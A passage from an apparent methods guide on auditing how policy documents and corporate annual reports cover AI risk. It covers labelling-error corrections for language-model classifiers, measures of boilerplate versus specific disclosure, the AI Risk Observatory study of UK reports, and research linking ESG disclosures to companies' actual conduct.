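Several of the eleven are named after remedies, not harms, including monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, and "macroprudential AI regulation", meaning rules that protect the financial system as a whole. A law that dealt with the same harm in another way could score zero. The author also chose the instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which leaves little room for banking law, where macroprudential rules usually appear.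 Crisis coordination is one of the eleven, but the post later says it fits none of the existing subcategories, so its low score may partly reflect how the author defined them.

An instrument's average score also depends on how finely the list divides each subject. An instrument that scores 2 on every safety risk and 0 on every economic risk averages 1 on a list with three risks of each kind. If someone splits the three economic risks into nine, the same instrument averages 0.5.

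The low enforcement scores in the post have a similar explanation. Only 2% of the scores for broad risk categories were 3, and no voluntary framework scored 3 on anything. These results follow almost automatically from the scale, which reserves 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The post shows that these 21 instruments contain little about economic harm, a useful finding about prominent AI policy. It doesn't show that governments leave economic harm unregulated, because the comparison mostly excludes labour, competition and financial laws.

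Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored the most recent national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The strategies of one group (Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates) covered all eight only lightly. Those strategies may be thin, but a strategy mainly about national security would also score low, because the list has no theme for it.

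The results also depend on the choice of document. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, which put the country in a group with a stronger emphasis on delivery. They note that the government's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group.

Auditors can find some of these problems by adding a column to the map where the model records any AI risk that fits no category. If that column has entries for many documents, the list doesn't suit them. Auditors can also mark cells as "not applicable" before running the model, such as the cell for economic harm in a safety framework that covers only catastrophic risks. Otherwise those cells will look like omissions.

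### Correcting an absence rate for labelling errors

A model's mistakes distort the share of documents that appear to omit a risk, but an auditor who knows how often it makes them can correct the figure. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of documents not covering the risk that the model leaves unmarked. The documents the model marks are a mixture of correct labels and false ones:

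observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the model finds a common risk in 40% of 1,000 documents, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the true rate is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or about 35%. The model correctly marked about 335 documents, wrongly marked 65 and missed 18. The risk is therefore absent from about 65% of the documents, rather than the 60% that the model left unmarked.

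The error is proportionally much larger for a rare risk. If the model marks the risk as present in 8% of 1,000 documents, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%. Only about 32 of the 80 marked documents cover the risk. The model also missed about four documents that cover it, but 920 documents are unmarked, so each empty cell is more than 99% likely to be correct. In this example, an auditor who skips the correction overstates how many documents cover the risk and understates how many omit it.

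A single false label can greatly change an estimate from a weighted sample. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 0.9% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge competitive dynamics, the risk that an AI race leads developers to neglect safety. Each sampled company outside the top 100 counts as nine, and none of the top 100 acknowledged the risk, so the estimate comes from just one company.

The correction works only with error rates measured for each risk. A specificity of 0.95 can't be right for multi-agent risks in the AGORA map, because it would have produced about 34 false labels and the model marked only nine documents. For governance failure, 0.95 is probably too high. If the model wrongly marked a quarter of the documents that don't cover it and found 95% of those that do, the true share would be about 20%, compared with the 39% the model marked.

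The model's error rates are also estimates. Suppose the auditor measured the specificity of 0.95 for the rare risk by reading 100 documents that don't cover it and found that the model had wrongly marked five as covering it. The real specificity could plausibly be between 0.89 and 0.98. At 0.92 the corrected rate falls to zero, and at 0.98 it rises to 6.8%.

Comparisons between groups of documents need particular care, because a model may make more mistakes on some kinds of document than on others. Suppose 20% of company statements and 20% of laws cover a risk, and the model's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.95 for the statements but 0.85 for the laws, perhaps because laws contain more governance language, it will mark 22% of the statements and 30% of the laws as covering it, and the auditor would report a gap of eight percentage points that doesn't exist.

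### Using a hand-read sample

In 2023, Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed design-based supervised learning, which corrects for such errors without assuming that they are the same in every group. An expert labels a random sample of documents, and the auditor then replaces every model label with

corrected label = model label + (*R*/π) × (expert label − model label)

where labels are 1 for covered and 0 for not covered, *R* is 1 if the expert read the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that document for the sample. Averaging the corrected labels gives the true rate. The auditor can also compare their averages across groups or use them in a regression.

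For the rare risk, an expert might read 200 of the 1,000 documents, so π is 0.2. Suppose the expert finds ten documents the model wrongly marked and one it missed. Each correction stands for five documents, so the estimate is 80 + 5 × (1 − 10) = 35, or 3.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points.

The model's labels didn't improve the estimate here. The expert found seven documents in the sample that cover the risk, and that count alone would give an estimate of 3.5%, with a margin of about 2.3 points. Egami and colleagues avoid much of this problem by first recalibrating the model's labels against the expert's, so a document the model marked as covering the risk might start at 0.4 instead of 1.

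Choosing some documents with a higher probability than others helps more, and the method allows this as long as the probabilities are known. The expert could read all 80 marked documents and a random 120 of the remaining 920. If 32 of the 80 cover the risk and none of the 120 does, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model missed at most about 21 documents, which puts the true rate between 3.2% and 5.3%. The expert still reads only 200 documents.

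The corrections also protect against an unlucky or selective choice of model and prompt. In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about a third of the hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half. Researchers who tried a few models and reworded their prompts could make almost any result look statistically significant.

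An auditor should therefore choose the model and prompt on one set of hand-labelled documents, record the choice, and measure errors on a different set. Rerunning the map with another model and a reworded prompt takes little work. If every run finds AI welfare in zero documents, the choice of model is unlikely to explain the absence, although all the models could miss the same mentions. If the count for governance failure drops from 267 documents to 120, the auditor should publish both figures and leave that risk out of any ranking.

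## Telling specific disclosure from boilerplate

A mention of AI risk in a company's annual report fills a cell in a coverage map, but it may reveal no more about the company's conduct than an empty cell would. Suppose 90% of companies with a process for managing AI risk write "we manage AI risk responsibly", and 80% of companies without one write it too. An auditor who starts with even odds that a company has a process should be only 53% sure after reading that sentence (0.9/1.7). Suppose also that 30% of companies with a process describe a particular test of a particular model, and 2% of companies without a process invent such a description. The same auditor should be 94% sure after reading one of these descriptions instead (0.30/0.32).

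These rates are invented, but a gap like this is plausible. A regulator can ask for the results of a test, but nobody can check whether a company manages risk "responsibly".

The absence of specific text is much weaker evidence than its presence. In this example, 98% of companies without a process describe no test, but so do 70% of companies with one. Finding no description therefore raises the chance that a company lacks a process from 50% to only 58% (0.98/1.68).

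Boilerplate is text that could appear unchanged in another organisation's document. Substantive disclosure names a specific mechanism, such as a model that wrongly rejects insurance claims, together with concrete controls, systems or targets. Generic warnings about AI are easy to find. In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's "Judgment Day"?* (Ervine, 2026), a securities lawyer's blog post, Ervine describes searching US filings for five minutes for warnings that AI might destroy humanity. The closest passages warned of reputational harm. One begins "Some uses of AI will present ethical issues and may have broad effects", which nearly any technology company could print.

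### Measuring shared, repeated and specific wording

Accounting researchers had ways to measure generic text long before companies wrote about AI. For *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014), the researchers analysed 87,608 English-language annual reports from 42 countries outside the United States. They looked for phrases of four consecutive words that many companies share, in three steps:

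1. Keep phrases that occur in at least 30% of a country's reports or, on average, at least five times per report.
2. Flag every sentence that contains a phrase found in at least 60% of the country's reports.
3. Remove the flag if the sentence contains a phrase found in more than 80% of them. These phrases are mostly ordinary expressions, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulators require.

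A report's boilerplate score is the percentage of its words that are in flagged sentences. The median was about 7%.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, used a different threshold for 75,991 10-Ks from 1996 to 2013. They counted as boilerplate every word in any sentence containing a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year, which came to 29% of the median filing. Because the two rules differ, the figures don't show that US companies write four times as much boilerplate as others. A phrase found in 85% of reports makes a sentence boilerplate under the second rule but exempts it under the first.

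Dyer and colleagues also measured two kinds of repetition. Redundant words are in sentences that a company repeats word for word elsewhere in the same filing. Sticky words are in sentences that share a phrase of at least eight words with the company's previous 10-K. The median filing had 37,370 words, of which 2,276 were redundant and 22,500 were sticky.

The median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. Nearly all of the growth came from three subjects on which new rules had required companies to write more: risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets. Companies for which a rule was probably less relevant often complied with especially generic and repetitive text. An auditor can expect the same from a rule on AI, because even a quarry operator that uses AI only to transcribe meetings would have to write something.

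Another measure tracks how much a company rewrites its disclosures from year to year. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, compared each year's management discussion, the part of the 10-K where managers explain the results, with the previous year's. Their change score is one minus the cosine similarity of the words in the two texts, so it is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no words in common. They gave common words less weight and corrected for length, since long documents share more words by chance. Companies rewrote more after larger changes in their operations, but the amount of rewriting declined over the years, and so did the stock market's reaction to it.

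Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity with software that counts the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and divides the total by the number of words in the risk section. One of their examples, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", has two names in nine words, while a version that mentions only a geographic segment and a supplier has none.

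The software's scores correlated highly with accounting students' hand ratings of a sample. Share prices moved more in the three days around a filing when its risk section was more specific, so investors apparently learned from the detail. But companies with more to lose from informing competitors wrote less specifically. A vague paragraph may therefore come from a company with good controls that it wants to keep private.

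### Two sentences on AI risk

Suppose an American insurer prints one of these sentences in its 10-K:

- **Generic:** "The use of artificial intelligence may expose us to risks that could adversely affect our business, financial condition and results of operations."
- **Specific:** "In March 2025 our Ohio claims model wrongly rejected 3% of claims, so a manager now reviews every rejection above $5,000."

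The first sentence has 22 words and the second has 21. Assume that "adversely affect our business" occurs in 70% of companies' filings and that the other phrases are all less common. The insurer also printed the generic sentence last year. If it prints that sentence again this year, it will appear in two places, whereas the specific sentence would appear once, replacing last year's generic one.

| Measure | Generic sentence | Specific sentence |
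|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate words, Lang and Stice-Lawrence's rule | 22 | 0 |
| Boilerplate words, Dyer and colleagues' rule | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant words | 22 in each place | 0 |
| Sticky words | 22 | 0 |
| Change from last year's sentence, using plain word counts | 0 | 0.87 |
| Names, dates and figures per 1,000 words | 0 | 190 |

The specific sentence scores better on nearly every measure, but small differences can change the results. If "adversely affect our business" occurred in 85% of filings instead of 70%, the generic sentence would pass the first rule and fail the second.

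Next year the insurer may still have the control and repeat the clause "a manager now reviews every rejection above $5,000". Repeating those eight words is enough to make the whole sentence count as sticky. A description of a control that is still in place can therefore get the same score as a paragraph that nobody has reviewed.

Counting names and figures also gives high scores to irrelevant detail. "In 2025 our Ohio and Texas offices worked with Microsoft to monitor AI risk" contains four names and dates in 14 words, or 286 per 1,000, which is higher than the score for the specific sentence. "A manager must approve the model before each release and can switch it off" scores 0, although it describes a real control, so a person or a language model has to judge what the words mean.

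### How the AI Risk Observatory graded UK reports

Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to tell specific disclosure from boilerplate. Their study, *The AI Risk Observatory*, covers 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. Some companies filed the same report in several formats, so the 1,561 documents for 2025 come from 884 companies. Counting companies instead of documents barely changes the main results.

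The process starts by searching for passages that contain a listed term, such as "machine learning", "ChatGPT" or "chatbot". Generic terms such as "data analytics" don't count. The program keeps up to two paragraphs of surrounding text on each side, which produced 24,189 passages.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash then classified the passages in two stages. In the first, it labelled each passage as describing the company's use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, harm that AI had caused, something vaguer about AI, or nothing about AI at all. A passage could have several labels. It was labelled as describing a risk only if it presented AI as a source of the danger, so a passage that mentioned the company's use of AI and separately mentioned hackers did not qualify.

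In the second stage, the model sorted each risk into ten categories, such as cybersecurity and workforce impacts. It also gave the passage one of three grades:

- **Boilerplate** could appear in almost any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".
- **Moderate** text names a risk area without concrete action, such as "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations".
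- **Substantive** text describes both a specific risk and a concrete response, such as spending £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a set date.

The insurer's generic sentence would be boilerplate and its specific one substantive.

### How far to trust the labels

Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with one person's labels for 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. For the risk label, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.97. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages that described a risk, and wrongly applied the label to about 22 of the other 373, or 6%.

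The recall figure covers only passages that passed the keyword filter, so it doesn't account for discussions that the keywords missed. It is probably also a little high, because the researchers reviewed only the passages on which the person and the model disagreed and so would not have caught a risk that both overlooked.

One false label is enough to count a report as mentioning AI risk, so a 6% rate of false labels among passages can produce a much higher error rate among reports. If errors are independent and none of its passages describes an AI risk, a report with six passages, about the average for those that mention AI, has a 31% chance of at least one false label. The true share of reports that discuss AI risk could therefore be well below the published 41.2% for 2025, although missed passages would make the published share too low. When Jaworski and Sutton counted only passages that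 explicitly blame AI for a risk, the share was 30.3%.

The finer labels are less reliable. For the ten risk categories, the average Jaccard similarity between the person's labels and the model's was 0.33. Jaworski and Sutton think much of the gap arose because the model often assigned valid labels that the person had left out. They give no precision or recall for the three grades, although their main conclusion about quality depends on those grades. All 30 reports came from large companies and appeared in 2023 or 2024, so the test gives little information about small companies or early reports.

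In the test, the model wrongly labelled 40 of the 474 passages as describing harm. At that rate, it would have given the label to about 2,000 of the 24,189 passages in the full collection, but it gave it to only nine. Jaworski and Sutton don't explain the difference. The test and the full run may have used different versions of the prompt or different settings, in which case the precision and recall figures may not describe the classifier that produced the published results.

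### What the UK reports contained

The share of reports that mention AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. The share graded substantive rose only from 0.3% to 4.3%. Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 67 were graded substantive.

Large companies wrote about AI risk far more often than small ones. The London Stock Exchange has a senior market, the Main Market, and a junior market, AIM. The FTSE 100 consists of the largest companies on the Main Market.

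| Share of 2025 reports that | AIM | Main Market, including the FTSE 100 | FTSE 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI risk | 6.4% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| Describe using AI | 30.4% | 55.6% | 79.8% |
| Mention AI at all | 36.8% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| Number of reports | 171 | 703 | 223 |

The AIM column implies that at least 41 of the 171 reports described using AI without mentioning any risk from it. Omitting AI risk is more informative when a company uses AI than when it doesn't, but two things weaken the evidence here. Although AIM companies must describe their principal risks, the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers how boards assess risks and controls, doesn't apply to them. The model's precision for the "using AI" label was also only 0.57, so some of the 41 may not use AI.

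The Main Market figure is uncertain too, because the data supplier had not assigned 676 of the 2025 reports to any market. When Jaworski and Sutton put most of them in the Main Market, its rate fell from 57.8% to 46.9%, and the gap with AIM shrank from 51 percentage points to about 40, which is still very large.

The reports almost never described actual harm. Nine passages, from seven reports, were labelled as harm. Jaworski and Sutton read all nine and judged that five, from four reports, described real incidents. They think the low count almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents happen, and they recommend looking in enforcement records, court filings and incident databases instead.

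### Why "not substantive" doesn't mean boilerplate

Only 4.3% of reports contain substantive disclosure, but most of the remaining text on AI risk is not boilerplate. Of the reports that mentioned AI risk, 78.5% had moderate disclosure and 11.0% had boilerplate.

Moderate text shows an auditor which risks a company, or its lawyers, thought worth naming, so it is reasonable evidence of growing attention to a subject. For instance, the number of reports that mentioned AI-generated misinformation or deepfakes rose from 1 in 2020 to 162 in 2025. Moderate text is poor evidence of controls, however. A moderate sentence about the EU AI Act could appear in thousands of reports, and it gives no information about what the company has done.

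The 4.3% figure also depends on how Jaworski and Sutton combined the grades. Each report gets the grade that most of its passages have, with ties going to the higher grade. A report with four moderate passages and two substantive ones therefore counts as moderate. An auditor looking for any description of a control needs the share of reports with at least one substantive passage, which could be much higher than 4.3%. Jaworski and Sutton have published the graded passages, so anyone can calculate that share.

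Grading passages separately can miss substantive disclosure. A company may describe a faulty pricing model in its risk section and the monthly test of that model forty pages later, under governance. Neither passage contains both the risk and the response, so neither counts as substantive.

### Why companies write so little that is specific

Jaworski and Sutton offer four explanations, which may all be partly true. Their data can't separate them, but other evidence could.

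| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Annual reports encourage cautious, general language about any new risk | The same companies describe their AI controls in detail elsewhere, such as on their websites or in letters to regulators |
| Companies have not yet built the controls | Internal records contain few tests, approvals or incident logs |
| Companies mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it | Mentions spread soon after guidance or rivals' reports, and the text then barely changes |
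| Specific statements invite lawsuits or alarm investors | Internal records show working controls, and the companies most exposed to lawsuits write the least about them |

The second and fourth explanations predict the same vague paragraph, so an auditor can't tell which is right without looking inside the company. A disclosure rule could reveal controls that already exist, but if there are none, it may mostly produce more text.

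Existing data allow a partial test of the second explanation. If companies write vaguely because their controls are new, those that have written about AI risk the longest should be the most specific. The overall figures seem to count against this, since the substantive share of reports that mention AI risk has stayed near 10% since 2023. But vague reports from newcomers could be masking improvement among experienced companies. About 187 reports mentioned AI risk in 2023, and 643 did in 2025. Suppose 187 of the 643 came from experienced companies, and 20% of those were substantive. Then only about 7% of the other 456 would have to be substantive to produce the same total of 67. Tracking each company over time would show whether the experienced ones have become more specific.

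A rule change will soon provide another test. For financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. AIM companies are exempt. If Main Market reports become more specific about AI while AIM reports stay the same, annual reports evidently could have been specific all along. An auditor would still need older internal records to learn whether the companies already had the controls or built them because of the rule.

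Experiments provide little evidence that detail puts investors off. *Fruitless effort?* reports that non-professional investors judged a company more favourably when it described its risk management specifically than when it left the subject out. In *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, greater specificity made people more willing to invest when the text focused on the causes of a risk. But the participants could not sue the company or copy its methods, so the experiments leave out two of the main reasons companies have for staying vague.

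### The case for standard wording

Lawyers have good reason to recommend standard wording, at least in the United States. A 1995 law protects companies' forecasts from many shareholder lawsuits if "meaningful" warnings accompany them. Congress wanted those warnings to be specific, but *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) reports that judges were less likely to find a risk section inadequate if it was longer and less specific. SEC staff were also less likely to send a critical letter about risk factors worded like those of other companies in the industry.

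A broad warning covers more possible disasters than a narrow one. When judges ruled against a company, they most often said it had omitted an important risk. Judges also follow precedent, and one court accepted a warning because it was nearly identical to wording an appeals court had already approved. These findings are correlations and cover US law, so they can't show why UK companies write as they do.

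The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that courts may not credit broad warnings about AI and that a warning repeated unchanged from year to year may suggest the risk has already materialised. The publisher, a law firm that represents investors who sue companies, has an interest in this argument. The two positions are compatible, because vague wording may have worked well on average in past cases and still fail to protect a company that knew of a specific AI problem and left it out.

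Standard wording can also help readers. Accounting standard-setters want reports to be comparable, and Lang and Stice-Lawrence measure comparability by how closely a report's vocabulary matches that of similar companies. They therefore treat similar vocabulary as good but shared phrases as bad, although the same paragraph can produce both. Dyer and colleagues add that standard text may make unusual statements easier to spot.

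The most useful standard text for an auditor would be answers to a fixed question. If a regulator required every bank to complete the sentence "We tested our loan model for unequal refusal rates on the following dates", an auditor could easily compare the answers and spot any bank that left the space blank. A program that looks for shared phrases would still mark every answer as boilerplate.

### Text that language models draft

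Companies copied one another's wording long before language models could write it. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reports that, according to a director at one of the four largest accounting firms, the firm keeps a database of risk factors to help clients draft their own. Jaworski and Sutton cite a newer concern, which the legal scholar Iris Chiu raised in 2025, that companies may use generative AI to write risk factor sections, which changes who the author is and how far readers can rely on the text.

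A language model could also defeat the measures. It can reword a copied paragraph until no four-word phrase matches, so boilerplate would look original. It can rewrite the same paragraph every year, which would raise the change score although nothing in the company had changed. It can add places, dates and product names on request. Jaworski and Sutton have published their full grading prompts, as good practice requires, so a company could ask a model for a paragraph that earns the top grade.

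Companies still risk penalties for false statements, and a model that works from genuine test records could make honest detail easier to write. But invented detail would become easier to write too. If 10% of companies without a process described a fictitious test, up from 2%, an auditor who read such a description should be only 75% sure that the process exists, down from 94%. Asking for the record behind the description would restore most of the lost confidence. The insurer with the Ohio claims model, for example, should be able to produce a list of the rejections above $5,000 that a manager reviewed last month.

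## What ESG disclosures predicted

Testing whether companies' statements generally match their conduct takes comparable records from hundreds of companies. Such records have existed for decades in parts of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. The US government publishes data on companies' toxic releases, and patent offices publish their inventions. Researchers have compared these records with what companies wrote and what they left out.

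### How to test text against practice

A useful test of ESG disclosures needs an outcome that doesn't come from the company's own text. Toxic releases and patents are fairly good outcomes, because companies have less control over them than over what they write in an annual report. ESG ratings are worse, because rating agencies rely heavily on what companies publish. A correlation between reports and ratings may only show that the ratings are based on the reports.

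Language models can now do the reading in such tests, but the choice of outcome matters as much as before. *DeepGreen* (2025) uses one to score greenwashing, or overstating an environmental record, by Chinese companies. Its main hypothesis is that regulators penalise greenwashers more often. Regulators decide on penalties, so companies don't report the outcome themselves. But penalties reflect only violations that inspectors find. If inspectors visit companies with bold green claims more often, those companies will receive more penalties even if they pollute no more than others.

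The disclosures should also predate the outcome they are used to predict. Cho, Maurice and colleagues (2016), in *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?*, describe how other oil companies wrote significantly more about the environment after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. That additional text was a response to the spill, so it could not have predicted it.

Company size and industry can make disclosures seem linked to incidents when they aren't. Suppose 80 of 100 large companies and 20 of 100 small ones describe AI controls. The next year, 20% of the large companies and 5% of the small ones have an AI incident, whether or not they described controls. Of the 100 companies that described controls, 17 have an incident (16 large and 1 small). Of the 100 that didn't, 8 do. Descriptions of controls therefore look like a warning sign, but the difference disappears when companies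 of the same size are compared.

Finally, the researcher should fit the model to some companies and use it to predict the conduct of others, because an auditor always works with companies outside the sample. In the Southern Methodist University working paper, the link between AI claims and later patents didn't improve predictions for those companies.

### Do polluters write more or less?

Two well-known studies of US companies reached opposite conclusions about whether heavier polluters disclose more. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Patten, 2002) compared what 131 companies wrote about the environment in their 1990 annual reports with their toxic releases in 1988. It found that the worse polluters wrote more, after controlling for size and industry. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson,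 Li and colleagues, 2008) studied 191 companies in the five most polluting US industries and found that the cleaner ones disclosed more. Disclosing little would therefore suggest a cleaner company in the first sample and a dirtier one in the second.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Patten used annual reports, while Clarkson and colleagues looked only at information that companies had chosen to publish in sustainability reports and on websites. They scored it with an index based on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used voluntary standard. The index was meant to improve on earlier ones as a measure of a company's commitment to protecting the environment. Such a choice can reverse a result, as an invented pair of companies shows.

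| Number of statements | Cleaner company | Dirtier company |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on releases, spending or targets | 5 | 2 |
| General claims, such as "we care about the environment" | 1 | 8 |
| All statements | 6 | 10 |

Dirtier companies appear to disclose more than cleaner ones if a researcher counts every statement, but less if the researcher counts only figures. The general claims seem to come disproportionately from companies under pressure. Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, an account of the Clarkson study, says that companies shamed by negative media coverage tend to disclose more "soft" information that is hard to verify.

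Results also depend on which companies a study includes. Patten found that the link between pollution and disclosure was stronger outside environmentally sensitive industries. A software company has little reason to mention the environment unless it has a toxic leak to explain. In steel or oil, every company faces questions about the environment, so heavy polluters don't stand out by answering them.

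Later work doesn't fully support these explanations, though they are plausible. A 2007 study by Ling applied the Clarkson team's framework to 74 US companies with a different measure of pollution, and found that dirtier companies disclosed more. Cho and colleagues then combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies. The average correlation between environmental performance and disclosure was 0.013, practically zero, and the reported p-value implies a 95% range of about −0.09 to 0.11. About 82% of the variation between the studies was more than chance would produce. Cho and colleagues found that the disclosure measure, the performance measure, the country and the type of industry didn't explain this variation, but with only 16 studies they could have detected only large effects.

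A correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. Suppose five companies, ranked from worst to best environmental performance, publish 9, 5, 3, 5 and 9 pages on the environment. The correlation between performance and page count is exactly zero, even though the best and worst companies write the most. Two of the studies that Cho and colleagues reviewed, one of 363 US companies and one of 533 Chinese companies, found this U-shape. The best performers apparently wrote to advertise their record and the worst to defend it. If this pattern is general, the companies that write least are mostly middling performers, and an auditor who assumes they are the worst will overlook the poor performers that write at length.

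### Vague promises and emissions

If the amount of text is such a poor guide, its specificity may be a better one. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, studied 14,584 annual reports that about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index published for the years 2010 to 2020. They used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related text, to find climate commitments and judge whether each was specific. Their cheap talk index is

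vague commitments / all commitments

so a report with 20 commitments, 15 of them vague, scores 0.75. They then compared the index with growth in greenhouse gas emissions, allowing for country, sector and year.

Over the whole period, companies with vaguer commitments did not increase their emissions faster, but between 2017 and 2020 they did. If the growth figures are proportions, an index 0.1 higher was associated with total emissions growing about three percentage points faster. Total emissions include those of suppliers and customers, which are the hardest to measure. For emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, the link was weaker and statistically significant in only one of two versions of the model.

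An auditor should not use these results to rank companies. The index and the emissions growth come from the same year, and companies write their annual reports after the year ends, so the study didn't test whether vague text predicts emissions. The full model, including country and sector effects, explained only about 7% of the variation in total emissions growth, so emissions fell at many companies with vague reports.

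In a second test in the study, companies with vaguer commitments had slightly more negative environmental news coverage the following year. This link was clear for 2017 to 2020 and borderline for the whole period. Bad coverage was also associated with vaguer commitments, which suggests some companies respond to a scandal by making promises.

Bingler and colleagues also compared the scores of companies involved in three climate initiatives. Companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a voluntary reporting framework, scored about 3.5 points higher on the index, meaning that more of their commitments were vague. Companies that publicly adopted emissions targets verified by an outside body scored about the same as others. Companies under pressure from Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that questions large emitters directly, scored about 6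 points lower. The pressured companies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that questions from investors improve the specificity of disclosures more than publicly supporting a framework does.

The index also cannot score a report with no climate commitments, because the result would be 0/0. The study therefore compares companies that made vague commitments with companies that made specific ones. It gives no information about companies that promised nothing, which limits its use for an audit of missing terms.

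Two other studies examined whether talk about climate predicts later emissions. Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2024), in *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, analyzed earnings calls at 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024. Companies that talked about climate more than their standard characteristics would predict tended to cut their carbon dioxide emissions later. Grenestam (2022), in *Walking the Talk?*, measured the share of emissions-related text in the annual reports of 141 large companies in the EU's carbon market from 2013 to 2019. The share rose, but it generally didn't predict future changes in emissions or match past ones.

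The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Companies can add text to an annual report more easily than they can make time for a topic on an earnings call. With 141 companies, Grenestam could easily have missed a weak effect. Dzieliński and colleagues also removed the talk expected of any similar company. An auditor can do this too by comparing a company's AI text with the average for companies of its size and industry, because two pages on AI risk mean more from a quarry operator than from a bank.

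### Diversity statements and the people employed

In *Diversity Washing* (2024), Baker, Larcker and colleagues compared how much companies said about diversity, equity and inclusion with the gender and racial make-up of their staff. The sample covered almost all US public companies from 2008 to 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *CEOs Touting Diversity May See Big Benefits Even Without Action* (2023). The researchers call a company a diversity washer if it talks about diversity too much given how diverse its workforce is.

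Diversity washers were more likely than other companies to incur discrimination violations and to attract bad news about their treatment of staff. Yet they got higher scores from ESG rating organisations and more money from ESG-focused institutional investors. Anyone who had relied on ESG scores to judge how these companies behaved would have concluded that they treated their staff well.

The result shows that some companies' statements overstate their record, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to identify those companies from the text alone. If two companies write the same three pages about diversity and only one has a diverse workforce, the other is a diversity washer. The gap between a company's statements and its workforce could also predict violations even if the statements carried no information, because a company with few women or minority employees may be more likely to discriminate.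 An auditor needs workforce data to calculate the gap, and with those data the text may add little.

Auditors of AI statements face the same problem. They can't tell whether a company's ten pages on responsible AI are excessive without knowing how many of its systems the company tests.

### Companies that reported no research spending

Missing disclosures are easier to interpret for research spending, because companies that do research usually have a number to report. US accounting rules require them to disclose relevant spending on research and development (R&D). *Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty* notes that about half of the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange still give no R&D figure, not even a zero.

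Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, checked the patent records of companies that left R&D spending blank in their reports. Of these companies, 10.5% filed for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported zero. Their patent filings resembled those of companies that reported R&D spending, excluding the top 5% to 10%. *Mismeasuring innovation around the world* found a similar pattern across 29 countries. Patenting companies that reported no R&D figure averaged 23.69 patents a year, compared with 25.73 for companies that reported spending.

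The 10.5% figure probably underestimates how often companies that left a blank did research, since many companies do research without patenting anything. But most of the blanks came from companies with no patents, so a blank was still some evidence of little research, though much weaker evidence than a reported zero.

Koh and Reeb also studied companies that had to change auditor for reasons outside their control. After the change, those that had patents but had reported no R&D figure became more likely to report one. Changing auditor is unlikely to make a company start doing research, so at least some of the earlier blanks probably came from reporting decisions.

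Replacing blanks with zeros is the same mistake as recording a company that doesn't mention AI controls as having none. In a coverage map, "we do not use AI to decide claims" and no mention of claims both leave the AI controls cell empty. Auditors should record the two separately, because the R&D figures suggest that an explicit denial is far more reliable than a blank.

### Companies that hide good work

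Companies that don't report their research spending may be careless or may want to hide it from competitors. Some also keep quiet about achievements that seem likely to win them praise. Researchers call this greenhushing when the achievements are environmental.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) covers 1,512 large listed companies from 2003 to 2022. It scores each company's internal action with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had adopted environmental criteria for choosing suppliers, and its public reporting and endorsements with another 24 questions. Companies that did more internally usually disclosed more the following year. But when the researchers accounted for each company's earlier disclosure, disclosure rose only up to the sixth of ten groups ordered by internal action, and then fell.

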